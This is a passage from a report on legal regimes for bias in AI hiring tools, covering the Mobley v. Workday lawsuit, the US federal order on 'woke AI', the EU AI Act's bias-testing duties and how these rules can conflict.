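A rejected job applicant has no offensive post or picture to share as evidence of bias. The best-known attempt to hold a hiring-software company responsible is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has had anxiety and depression, alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him and similar applicants because of race, age and disability (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024). The case concerns automated screening in general, not necessarily language models.

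Workday sells software to employers and does not hire for them, so the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law applied to Workday. It accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed further claims under California's anti-discrimination law to go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin held Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, even for applicants living outside California, because it allegedly builds and runs its tools there. Lin also let one applicant pursue a claim that the tools infer illness from medical leave and patterns of treatment,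 but dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

The ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated. News reports described it as a ruling that Workday must face class-action claims, but the court has yet to decide whether applicants can sue as a class on most of the claims. The exception is age, where Lin gave preliminary approval in 2025 to a collective claim that more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

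Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that employers switch on and configure the tools themselves, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert could not analyse age. The plaintiffs can't use Workday's own bias-testing data either, because a judge ruled on 1 June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The lawsuit could therefore end without showing how the software treats any group.

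Much of the case depends on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory if it disadvantages a protected group without good justification, regardless of intent. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin identified this as the critical issue for applicants over 40. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights law, but applicants can still bring such claims. In July 2026, Law360 reported that Lin had refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether federal age law allows applicants to bring them.

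### The US order on "woke AI"

The presidential order of 23 July 2025 covers only language models that federal agencies buy. It requires "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and openness about uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality", which means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

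The order's main example of an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Its definition of DEI groups discrimination by race or sex, which almost everyone opposes, with "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and concepts such as unconscious bias, although this debate usually keeps them separate. Training a model to make half of its imaginary engineers women could therefore count as DEI, while leaving the proportions found in human text probably would not.

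In practice, the obligations are mostly about disclosure. Companies can comply by sharing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and a published rulebook like OpenAI's Model Spec seems to be the kind of document the order calls for. Guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing rules and to let staff report answers that break them. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

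Crowell's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance mainly requires sellers to explain how they built, trained and modified their models, and does not ban any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves. Under the order, however, if an agency ends a contract because the seller broke the principles and did not fix the problem, the seller pays the cost of shutting the system down.

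### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses the opposite concern, that developers will do too little about bias. It classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not specify whether the goal is equal treatment or equal outcomes, or how much correction is enough.

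These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that they will apply to recruitment and the other uses on the same list from 2 December 2027.

The same amendment made it easier to look for bias. Developers usually need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, but European privacy law treats that information as especially sensitive. The new *Article 4a*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions: synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, access is secure, and the developer deletes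 the data once it has corrected the bias. The permission also covers other AI systems and models, so the developer of a general chatbot could use it.

### Where the demands pull apart

The earlier example of a job that requires a certificate shows how these rules can conflict. A model that applies the requirement equally to everyone passes 60 of the 100 men but only 40 of the 100 women, two-thirds of the men's rate. That is below the four-fifths that American regulators treat as a warning sign, and rejected women could claim disparate impact. The employer would then have to show that the job needs the certificate.

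Suppose the developer responds by training the model to pass 50 of each. This closes the gap, but the ten men who lose their places could complain that the model rejected them because of their sex, which American employment law also forbids. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. If a federal agency used the model, the adjustment could also count as discrimination under the order on "woke AI".

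Dropping the certificate for everyone, if the job doesn't need it, avoids most of this conflict. Training a model to ignore employment gaps that may reflect medical leave would too, as long as it ignores them for every applicant. These corrections change which evidence counts and leave the applicant's group out of the decision. They are hard to make with general feedback training, because a developer who trains on raters' preferences does not directly choose which features of a CV the model uses.

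US law may also fail to cover accidental over-correction. The federal order forbids only judgements that developers encode intentionally, so it might not cover the slight preferences for women or Black candidates found in many of the hiring audits, if these are a side effect of training. A disparate-impact claim requires no intent, but a preference of one or two percentage points would be hard to prove in court. In Europe, developers of hiring software will have to look for such preferences from December 2027, and Article 10 makes no exception for those that favour a disadvantaged group.

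The federal order encourages companies to share their evaluations with the agencies that buy their models, but the ruling on Workday's bias tests gives them a reason to run such tests through their lawyers and keep the results confidential. A company that sells the same model to a government agency and to private employers may struggle to do both, because showing privileged results to a customer can forfeit the right to withhold them from rejected applicants.
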